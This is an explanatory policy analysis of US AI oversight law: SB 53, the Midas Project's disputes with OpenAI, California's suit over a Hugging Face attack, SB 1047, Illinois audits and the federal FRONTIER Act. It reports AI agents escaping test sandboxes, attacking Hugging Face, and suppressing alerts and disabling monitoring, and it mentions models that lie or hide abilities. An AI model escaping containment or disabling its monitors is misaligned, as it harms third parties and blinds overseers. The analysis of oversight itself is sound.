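A legislature could also require an employer to write down why it thinks its tool is not covered. The record would name the software, describe how recruiters use its output, and be dated and signed by someone responsible. It would work like the written exemptions suggested earlier for model releases. DCWP could then pick 50 employers that had published nothing and ask each for either an audit or a signed explanation.

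Illinois has drafted rules that would require employers to tell candidates and employees which AI tool they use and for what decisions, and to keep the notices and related records of AI use for four years. The duty would apply whenever AI influences or facilitates a covered employment decision, which leaves employers less room than New York's test does to argue that they aren't covered. The rules were still a draft in June 2026, and the state had postponed a hearing on them, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut has passed a law that will require notices from October 2027, but only where a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in the decision, so employers there may also be able to argue that they aren't covered.

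An employer's written explanation might state that recruiters give the score little weight when in fact they follow it almost every time. To check this, an inspector would need a log of the scores and of what happened to each candidate. Suppose the tool marked 1,000 applicants as unsuitable and the recruiters rejected 990 of them. That would cast doubt on the explanation but not disprove it, because the recruiters might have rejected most of the same people without seeing the score. If the log also showed that they rejected these applicants within seconds, without opening their applications, the explanation would be very hard to believe.

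## California's transparency law and the disputes over OpenAI's releases

Outsiders could not tell which New York employers had to publish an audit. California's frontier AI law largely avoids that problem because it binds a few big companies that announce their models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law took effect in January 2026. By September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, had accused OpenAI of breaking it at least three times.

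### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but it does not prescribe any particular test. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before deciding to release the model. The law addresses catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage, for example because a model helped build a weapon or evaded its developer's control.

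Under California's law, a test is compulsory only if the developer has promised in its published framework to run it, and the developer can change the framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. During that time it could release a model under rules the public has not seen, so an investigator would need a dated internal record to know which version applied on the release date.

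A vague commitment is also hard to violate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent, partly because many elements were missing or underspecified. The criteria were demanding, and SB 53 does not require developers to meet them.

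A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card. The duty applies when a developer makes a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company running a trial like Microsoft's in India might try to claim that exception.

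Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models used inside the company, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

SB 53 also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

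Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law sets no daily penalty, so a court might treat a skipped test as one violation however long the model stays on sale. A developer that gained $30 million by launching early, as in the earlier example, would then profit even if it were certain to be caught. The court would have to find more than 30 violations for the penalties to exceed that gain.

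### The records a developer must keep

SB 53's one record-keeping rule applies to redactions. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years. A developer that publishes a short summary without redactions does not have to keep any records under this rule.

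The law does not require a developer to keep raw test results, a log of test runs, a copy of the version it tested or the minutes of the release decision. The transparency report must state the model's release date, but it does not have to give the dates of the tests or identify the tested version. An investigator may therefore be unable to prove that the tests covered the released model, even if the developer published everything the law requires.

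Employees can fill some of the gaps. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. Someone who discovered a missing review like the one in India would no longer have to approach a director after a meeting.

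But employees can report only what they notice. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### The disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made its first allegation in February 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. It based the allegation on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities.

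OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as the first the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI used three sets of tests, which covered hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications and attacks on simulated networks. Earlier models fell short on at least one set, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out, so it said it was "activating the associated safeguards".

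The Midas Project argued that some of those safeguards were missing. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that under the framework, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these in place before the release. Gallagher, who works for the Midas Project, writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

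OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the system card had clarified it. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

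Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, and that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

A court could interpret the framework without seeing any test results, but to decide whether the model lacked autonomy, it would need the proxy tests and the Safety Advisory Group's reasons. It might also ask why OpenAI made the cautious assumption about hacking, where it could not rule out a High rating, but accepted proxy tests as sufficient evidence about autonomy. There may be a sound explanation, and minutes of the group's discussion would be the natural place to look for it.

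The system card partly serves the purpose of the written exemption suggested earlier for GPT-4 Turbo. It is public and dated, so OpenAI can show that it did not invent its reading after the Midas Project complained. The card does not show when OpenAI adopted that reading, which could have been months before the tests or only after the company realized that the model lacked the safeguards.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

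A numerical promise leaves less room for this kind of argument. Gallagher describes a framework that Elon Musk's company xAI published in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. It barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later xAI released a programming model that scored 71.9 percent. Anyone could see that the score exceeded the limit, but xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The framework also needed to state clearly which models the limit covered.

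Even a clear rule does not help if outsiders cannot tell which model they are using. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The higher score makes that plausible, but a better way of using the old model could also have raised it. As with the Bing test in India, a log of which model answered users would show which explanation is correct.

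### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy SB 53. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. OpenAI set out three tiers of increasing danger for each risk except manipulation, where it called its approach exploratory. OpenAI also kept using its Preparedness Framework.

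In September the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not published the tiers for any major model released since May. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of Fortune's reporting, the group named the GPT-5.6 preview released in June, the full version released in July, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The group said these models' system cards had no sections matching the four risks.

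OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it published its results in system cards and safety frameworks, and that the Preparedness Framework was still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. According to OpenAI, the newer document explained how those practices fitted the legal requirements. OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level under the Preparedness Framework.

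That rating gives readers much of what a cyber tier would. Loss of control is harder for OpenAI to explain this way because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no separate category for it. The group acknowledged that Astra's system card discussed human control and described a system for monitoring misbehaviour in real time. But it argued that without a tier, readers could not tell whether these were the safeguards OpenAI had promised for a model of that kind. A published tier might not have helped much, since OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards in the framework without listing which ones each tier requires.

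OpenAI also does not expressly promise in the framework to publish the tiers. It wrote that it uses them "where appropriate and practicable". But it also wrote that it documents the results of its risk assessments in the transparency report required by California's SB 53, which must include a summary of those results. If a tier is one of the results, leaving it out could make the summary incomplete. OpenAI could answer that a summary may describe a result without giving its label.

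Anyone with the framework and the system cards can follow this argument and check whether a section is missing, but a missing section does not show whether OpenAI skipped a test. The system card would have the same gap if OpenAI had assessed Astra for loss of control and assigned a tier but left it out, run the tests without assigning a tier, or not made the assessment at all. The last would be the most serious, because OpenAI wrote in the framework that it estimates the likelihood and severity of loss of control and evaluates covered models before deployment.

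The framework does give an investigator a specific document to ask for, because OpenAI promised to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions in which that justification might no longer hold. The Attorney General could request the justification for Astra, just as Helen Toner requested the approvals for the GPT-4 features. If OpenAI could not produce one, the state would have good evidence that the company had not followed its framework, without having to evaluate the model. But OpenAI did not say in the framework how long it keeps these justifications, or whether each one names the exact version it covers.

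Even the public evidence can change. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and amended it six days later. Among other changes, OpenAI clarified which alignment evaluations it had constructed after training and said more about their limitations. It listed the changes in a public log, but SB 53 does not require developers to log changes or keep the earlier version. Since the report is due by the day of release, an enforcer should save a copy that day.

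### California's suit over the test runs

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over tests it had run. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. The tests undoubtedly took place, and the dispute is over whether OpenAI ran them under the controls it had described to the public.

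Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The first covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Neither claim is directly under SB 53, but a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

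SB 53 would have been hard to apply here. A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available for others to use, and these models were still experimental. OpenAI's framework covers externally deployed models and only some risks from internal use. The duty to report "critical safety incidents" is also narrow. It mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

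The Unfair Competition Law reaches more conduct, but its penalties are smaller. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations and held both named OpenAI entities liable, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The court could reach a different total by counting another way, for example by the number of misleading statements. The state also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those orders could matter far more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size.

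Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes, isolated environments that were strong enough to prevent real-world damage. OpenAI had made a similar statement in a passage on insider threats in its *Frontier Governance Framework*: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress [limits on outgoing connections] by default." To show that such assurances were misleading, the state has to compare them with how OpenAI ran its tests.

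In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. In a later newsletter, he more bluntly accused OpenAI of having "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Ignoring an alert means employees knew about the danger, whereas missing one may only mean that monitoring was poor. An alert log could help distinguish the two if it recorded who opened each alert and what they did next.

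Such a log might be incomplete. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did the same during the test runs, a lack of alerts would be poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

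The case also came to the state's attention in a way that a skipped test would not, because the attack had a victim, Hugging Face, with every reason to notice and complain. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. When a developer skips a test and the model happens to be safe, there is no victim to report it.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. According to The Vanguard USA, he said OpenAI had since tightened its safeguards, told the affected organizations, and released two reports, its own technical report and an independent one it had commissioned. The reports may be thorough, but they date from after the attack became public and cannot replace the logs and messages that employees produced at the time. No court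 had ruled on the allegations when the state sued.

### Subpoenas for test records

A subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or give testimony, can compel a developer to hand over internal test records that SB 53 does not require it to publish. At the end of September 2026, Bonta served one on OpenAI as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. His office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Pusateri said at the time that OpenAI looked forward to continuing to work with the office and would provide information about the incident.

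Less than seven weeks later, Bonta complained in the lawsuit that OpenAI had produced little useful information. He described the response as a "smattering" of public information, along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He said the messages described only selected incidents, and only in general terms. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but he alleged that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

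The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI, so it includes only incidents that the company detected and chose to count. It is not a count of cyberattacks. For each incident, an investigator would want to know which model was running, what test it was taking, what the monitoring system recorded and when an employee first saw the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* reports that Bonta's office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions.

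This is one side's account. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to do so, but in his quoted remarks he did not say which documents the company handed over. Companies often negotiate over a broad subpoena, and some of OpenAI's test records could help an attacker. A judge could compare the state's requests with OpenAI's response and decide whether the redactions were justified. The lawsuit also gives the state a second way to get the records, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

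Alabama had begun its own investigation in August, also under a consumer protection law. The subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General (2026) covers OpenAI's affiliates, employees and board members, and identifies the July attack by citing OpenAI's blog post about it. Two of its 16 requests are for records of other incidents, including any unauthorized intrusion by an OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The state also asks who at OpenAI raised safety concerns.

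Those names could be as useful as the documents, because if an employee remembers sending a warning that OpenAI has not produced, investigators know that a document is missing and roughly where to look. The request may also worry employees who raised concerns in confidence and did not expect OpenAI to give their names to a state government.

A subpoena cannot recover a record that nobody made, or one that a developer deleted before it had any reason to expect an investigation. Suppose California asked for the results of loss-of-control tests on a two-year-old release, and the developer replied that it had not kept them. Unless the developer had promised in its framework to keep the results, their absence would not by itself violate SB 53. The state would again have to argue over whether missing records show that the tests were not run.

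California could close that gap by requiring large developers to keep dated test results, the identity of the tested version and the release decision for at least five years. Investigators could then subpoena a specific file, and failing to keep it would itself be a violation. They would still need a reason to request it. Bonta had one because Hugging Face had noticed the attack, and his office is still asking anyone with relevant information to come forward.

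## From test records to annual audits in United States frontier AI bills

California's legislature had already passed a very similar rule in August 2024 as part of SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the following month. Lawmakers have since turned to annual audits. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026, and a federal bill contains an almost identical one. Both require developers to keep the annual auditor's report, but not the test records the auditor looked at.

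### The test-record clause in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) mainly covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. Before releasing one, a developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer also had to record the tests and results used in that assessment in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure".

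Under this clause, a developer that could not produce the record would have broken the law even if it had tested the model carefully, so an enforcer would not have had to prove that nobody ran the test.

The level of detail would also have discouraged forgery. An invented procedure is riskier than an invented score, because someone else may run it and get a different result. To repeat the test properly, though, an outsider needs the same version of the model, and the clause did not expressly require the developer to name that version or keep a copy. The clause also covered only tests "used in the assessment". A developer that ran five tests and left one unfavorable result out of its assessment could have argued that it did not need to record that test.

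The developer had to keep the record for as long as it made the model available and for five years after withdrawing it. The record would therefore always have outlasted a five-year limitation period that began at release.

SB 1047 also required two documents that would have helped an investigator. The developer had to keep its safety protocol with the date of every revision, which would show which of its own rules applied on the day of a release. Within 30 days of the release, its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance. The statement had to give the outcome of the assessment and describe the materials the signer had reviewed, so an executive might hesitate to sign it if nobody could find the test results.

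For a first violation, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which would be up to $20 million if that computing power had cost $200 million. The penalty applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer kept no test records for a model that turned out to be harmless, the Attorney General could ask a court to order the developer to comply but could not collect that penalty.

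New York's legislature passed a similar test-record clause in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, its frontier AI bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "substantially harmonized". Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois law has a test-record clause, so New York probably dropped its own in the amendment, likely for the sake of a common standard.

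### The annual audit in Illinois and in Congress

Illinois's AI safety law is the first of the California, New York and Illinois laws to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement does not begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

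Like SB 53, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it uses the same size thresholds. The auditor checks whether the developer did both, and whether it published a transparency report with each new model.

An auditor does not need a licence but must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that hopes to be rehired the next year has a reason to avoid being too strict.

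The auditor's signed report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the requirements
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- an assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the audit's methods and the kind of information that the auditor reviewed

The act does not define "substantially complied". Suppose a developer releases 12 models in a year and has promised ten tests for each. It runs all but one of the 120 tests, skipping a loss-of-control test on its most capable model. Because it ran more than 99 percent of the tests, an auditor could reasonably write that it had substantially complied. The auditor might still list the skipped test as a material deviation, but would first have to judge it material. SB 1047 left less to the auditor's judgment because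 it required the audit report to cover "any identified instances of noncompliance".

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. If either asks for the report itself, the developer may still withhold the redacted parts. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have demanded the full text.

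The federal bill, H.R. 9925, would create nearly the same audit nationwide. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that after the attack on Hugging Face, a cosponsor pushed for a committee session on the bill in September and for new language on containing models.

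By late November the sponsors were rewriting the bill. Trahan had released an outline of the new version but no full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires annual audits of developers that had revenue of more than $50 million over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor checks only whether the developer followed its framework, but has access to personnel and systems as well as the "materials" that the Illinois act provides. An auditor who found a gap in the files could therefore question the engineer who was supposed to run the test and search the company's computers for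 traces of it.

### Looking for a skipped test a year later

One clear advantage of an annual audit over the investigations in California and Alabama is that it doesn't require anyone to suspect a problem first. The auditor comes every year, whether or not an employee has complained or another company has been attacked. The audit also happens soon enough for people to remember the test, whereas the dispute over GPT-4 in India became public more than 18 months after the test. Employees may also be less willing to skip a test if they know an auditor will ask for the results.

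Whether an auditor discovers that a required test was skipped depends on what records the developer has kept. Suppose a developer releases a model in February 2029 and an auditor arrives the following January. The system card summarizes a loss-of-control test, so the auditor asks for the raw results. If the developer has kept dated results that name the model version, the auditor can check them in an afternoon. If the developer replies that it deletes raw results after six months, it has not broken the Illinois act unless it promised in its framework to keep them.

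The auditor could then look for indirect evidence, such as invoices for computing time or messages between the testers. If it found none, the test might have been skipped or the records might be incomplete, as in the earlier example of patchy records. An auditor with full access should be better able than an outsider to tell which, because it can search in more places. But it would need to be fairly sure before signing a report that accused its client of skipping a safety test.

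Auditors also tend to check only a sample of the files. An auditor that picked three of the developer's 12 releases at random would have a one in four chance of including the release with the skipped test. It could improve the odds by always choosing the most capable models, but neither text requires it to.

The auditor would have had an easier job under SB 1047 than in Illinois, where a missing record is a reason to ask more questions. SB 1047's annual audit covered the test-record clause along with the bill's other duties, so a missing record would itself have been a breach for the auditor to report.

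The difference grows after the auditor leaves. Illinois and the federal bill both require the developer to keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Suppose a former employee tells the Attorney General in 2032 that the developer never ran the loss-of-control test. The 2029 audit report might state that the developer substantially complied and that the auditor reviewed "evaluation records for selected releases". The Attorney General could not tell from this whether the auditor saw the record of that test. The report would name the people who did the audit, so an investigator could call them as witnesses, but after two years or more they might not remember one file among hundreds.

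### Restrictions on the auditor's notes

Auditors may have no notes to refresh their memory, because both texts allow the developer to restrict note-taking and "copying, retaining, or removing materials", and to require auditors to read documents on its premises. The developer may do this to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety.

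These reasons are serious because test records can contain dangerous or valuable information. To find out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, testers ask it for that help, and if it does well, the transcript may contain dangerous instructions. Red-teaming records may include prompts that still get past the model's safeguards. Details of how a developer trains and tests its models would be valuable to a rival. An audit firm that kept its own copies would give thieves a second place to steal them from, and it probably could not protect them as well as a large AI company could.

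Financial auditors in the United States work under the opposite rule. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, requires them to keep working papers under its standard AS 1215. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to learn from the papers what the team did and when, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The papers must also show who did the work and who reviewed it, and include significant findings that contradict the final conclusion. The firm must keep them for at least seven years. After completing the file, it may add documents if it records the date and reason, but it may not remove any.

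If AI auditors kept papers like these, the investigator in 2032 could see from the file whether anyone had examined the loss-of-control test, which version it covered and what date was on it. AI test records might help someone build a weapon, which financial records rarely do, so the AI rules cannot simply copy the PCAOB's. But even a financial auditor does not have to copy every document it inspects, and can often identify the document and describe what it found instead.

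An AI auditor could do the same on one page per test, recording the test's name, the model version, the date, the result against the developer's threshold, and who approved the release. None of this would help someone build a weapon, though a developer might want to keep some scores confidential. If the page were too sensitive to leave the building, the developer could store it in a safe that only the auditor can open.

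The Illinois act might already allow an auditor to insist on keeping working papers. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", and in financial auditing those standards require working papers. An auditor could refuse to certify the results if the developer banned notes altogether. The developer could answer that the act expressly lets it restrict notes, and the act does not settle which provision prevails. The legislature expected some papers to exist, because it exempted auditors' "work papers" and notes from public records requests in case the state obtained them, but it did not require auditors to write any.

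### Licensed verifiers in the federal bill

The U.S. House bill handles the records better in a separate section on the largest companies. That section applies to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Besides the annual audit, each would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

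The IVO has a broader job than the annual auditor. It assesses whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. It works continuously and reports at least every six months. It sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back a bad one. It can ask for records, staff interviews and access to systems at any time. An IVO that knew of a coming release could ask for the test results before the launch, although the bill does not require it to check every release in advance.

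The developer may impose security rules on the IVO only if they are "reasonable" and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report, so readers would know if the developer had kept it away from certain tests. The sponsors did not give the annual auditor the same protection.

Both the developer and the IVO must keep each full report and the "materials supporting the report" for at least five years after the assessment, and must show them to the government on request. Because the IVO has its own copy, a developer that altered or deleted its file would risk being caught.

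| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Illinois audit | Federal annual audit | Federal IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, among licensed bodies |
| Frequency of reports | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| What the developer must keep | Test records and audit report | Audit report | Audit report | IVO's report and supporting materials |
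| For how long | While the model is available, plus five years | While a model is deployed, plus five years | While a model is deployed, plus five years | Five years from the assessment |
| Express power to restrict notes | No | Yes | Yes | No, but narrow security rules allowed |

The IVO's file could still be incomplete. The developer would not have to keep a test result it never showed the IVO, because that result would not be among the materials supporting the report. The five-year retention period also begins when the IVO finishes its assessment, however long the model stays in use. The file for an assessment finished in March 2029 could be deleted in April 2034 while customers were still using the model.

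The bill also leaves subsection (l), the record-keeping rule, off the list of subsections that a very large developer can be fined for breaking. The list does include subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports and which a developer could hardly violate, so the drafters may have written the wrong letter.

As the text stands, though, the Attorney General could ask a court to order the developer to keep its records but could not fine it for destroying them, and the order would not recover records already deleted. An IVO risks a heavier penalty, because the Commerce Department's rules must provide for revoking its licence if it fails to meet its obligations.

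The Commerce Department could close part of the gap without waiting for Congress to correct the list. The bill directs the department to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days. If it required every framework to commit the developer to keeping dated test results, a developer that deleted them could be penalized for violating its framework.

### Daily penalties

That penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day "during which a violation continues" counts as a separate violation. The clause covers the transparency report, the annual audit and the duty to follow the framework.

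Suppose a developer releases a model on June 1 and does not publish the required transparency report until July 1. The report was due by the day of release, so it was missing for 30 days, and the maximum penalty is

30 × $1,000,000 = $30 million.

A court could impose less. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as engrossed (the version before the final one) has no daily penalty for late reports, so the maximum for the same delay would be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. It does have a daily penalty of only $1,000 for failing to register with the state.

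The federal figure depends on treating a late report as a continuing violation. A developer might dispute this by citing Volks Constructors, in which the D.C. Circuit held that failing to make an injury record was not a continuing violation. The government could reply that the developer can still publish the report on any day and chooses not to. It could also argue that Congress must have meant the daily clause to apply to something, and that a missing public document is the most natural example.

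A developer that skipped a pre-release test would have a stronger argument. If it promised in its framework to test each model before release, it could argue, like the utility in the power plant case, that the violation was complete on release day, so it owes at most $1 million. The government would answer that the duty to "comply with" a framework applies every day, and that the developer is out of compliance for as long as it offers the untested model. The bill does not define which violations continue.

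The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the penalty as "up to $1M per violation per day", which makes it sound as if penalties accumulate daily for every violation.

The developer could also point to the bill's registration rule, under which a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and owes $10,000 for each day of noncompliance. That wording clearly makes each day of operation without the statement a breach. A court might infer that Congress would have written the testing duty the same way if it had wanted the same result.

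A great deal of money could depend on the answer. If the government discovered the skipped test two years after release, the maximum would be $730 million for a continuing violation and $1 million for a completed one. The smaller penalty would not deter the developer in the earlier example, which gained $30 million by skipping its tests. The $730 million penalty sounds like more than enough. But without records, the enforcer in that example had only a 4 percent chance of investigating in time and proving its case. The expected penalty would be

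0.04 × $730 million = $29.2 million,

which is still slightly less than the gain. With the deposited records from the same example, the chance rises to 32 percent and the expected penalty to about $234 million.

Congress could settle the legal question by specifying that each day a developer offers a model without a required test is a separate violation. A developer that later discovered it had missed a test would then have a strong reason to withdraw the model, or to hide the mistake. Congress could reduce the temptation to hide it by stopping the daily penalty once the developer reports the missing test and runs it.

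### Arguments over licensed verifiers

The sponsors' main argument for IVOs is speed. In an explanation of the bill's predecessor, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) called private verifiers "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and said they could use the same technologies as the frontier labs. Licensing would also address a weakness of the Illinois model, under which any firm that can show competence may sign the audit. The Commerce Department would check an IVO's methods and independence from the industry before letting it start, and could later revoke its licence.

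Some of the companies that would have to hire IVOs favor the idea. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar arrangements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). They may believe that outside checks will make their models safer, but a licensing scheme could also protect large, established companies from competitors. Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, co-wrote a September paper that warned of such "regulatory moats". The bill reduces that risk by applying the IVO requirement only to companies that have already spent $10 billion.

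The paper also warned of capture, in which the checker comes to serve the company it checks. This could happen under the bill, since the developer would still choose its IVO and presumably pay it. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, said lawmakers in his state were trying to work out how to prevent such conflicts of interest in AI audits (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The government could address the problem by assigning an IVO to each developer and collecting the fee itself.

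The bill would also protect an IVO from claims over catastrophic harm caused by a model it assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without that protection, perhaps few firms would accept the work, because one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But the threat of lawsuits helps keep financial auditors careful, and an IVO would risk little beyond losing its licence.

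Bogen's most practical objection is that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". An IVO that found a skipped test could report it to the government and recommend corrective action, but it could not stop the release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. A skipped test alone would rarely be enough to trigger this process, because failing to check for a danger doesn't show that the danger exists.

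It is also unclear what an IVO should measure. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, said lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. This objection is stronger against judging whether safeguards are adequate than against checking whether a test took place. An auditor needs no new science to check that a test report is dated before the release and names the right model.

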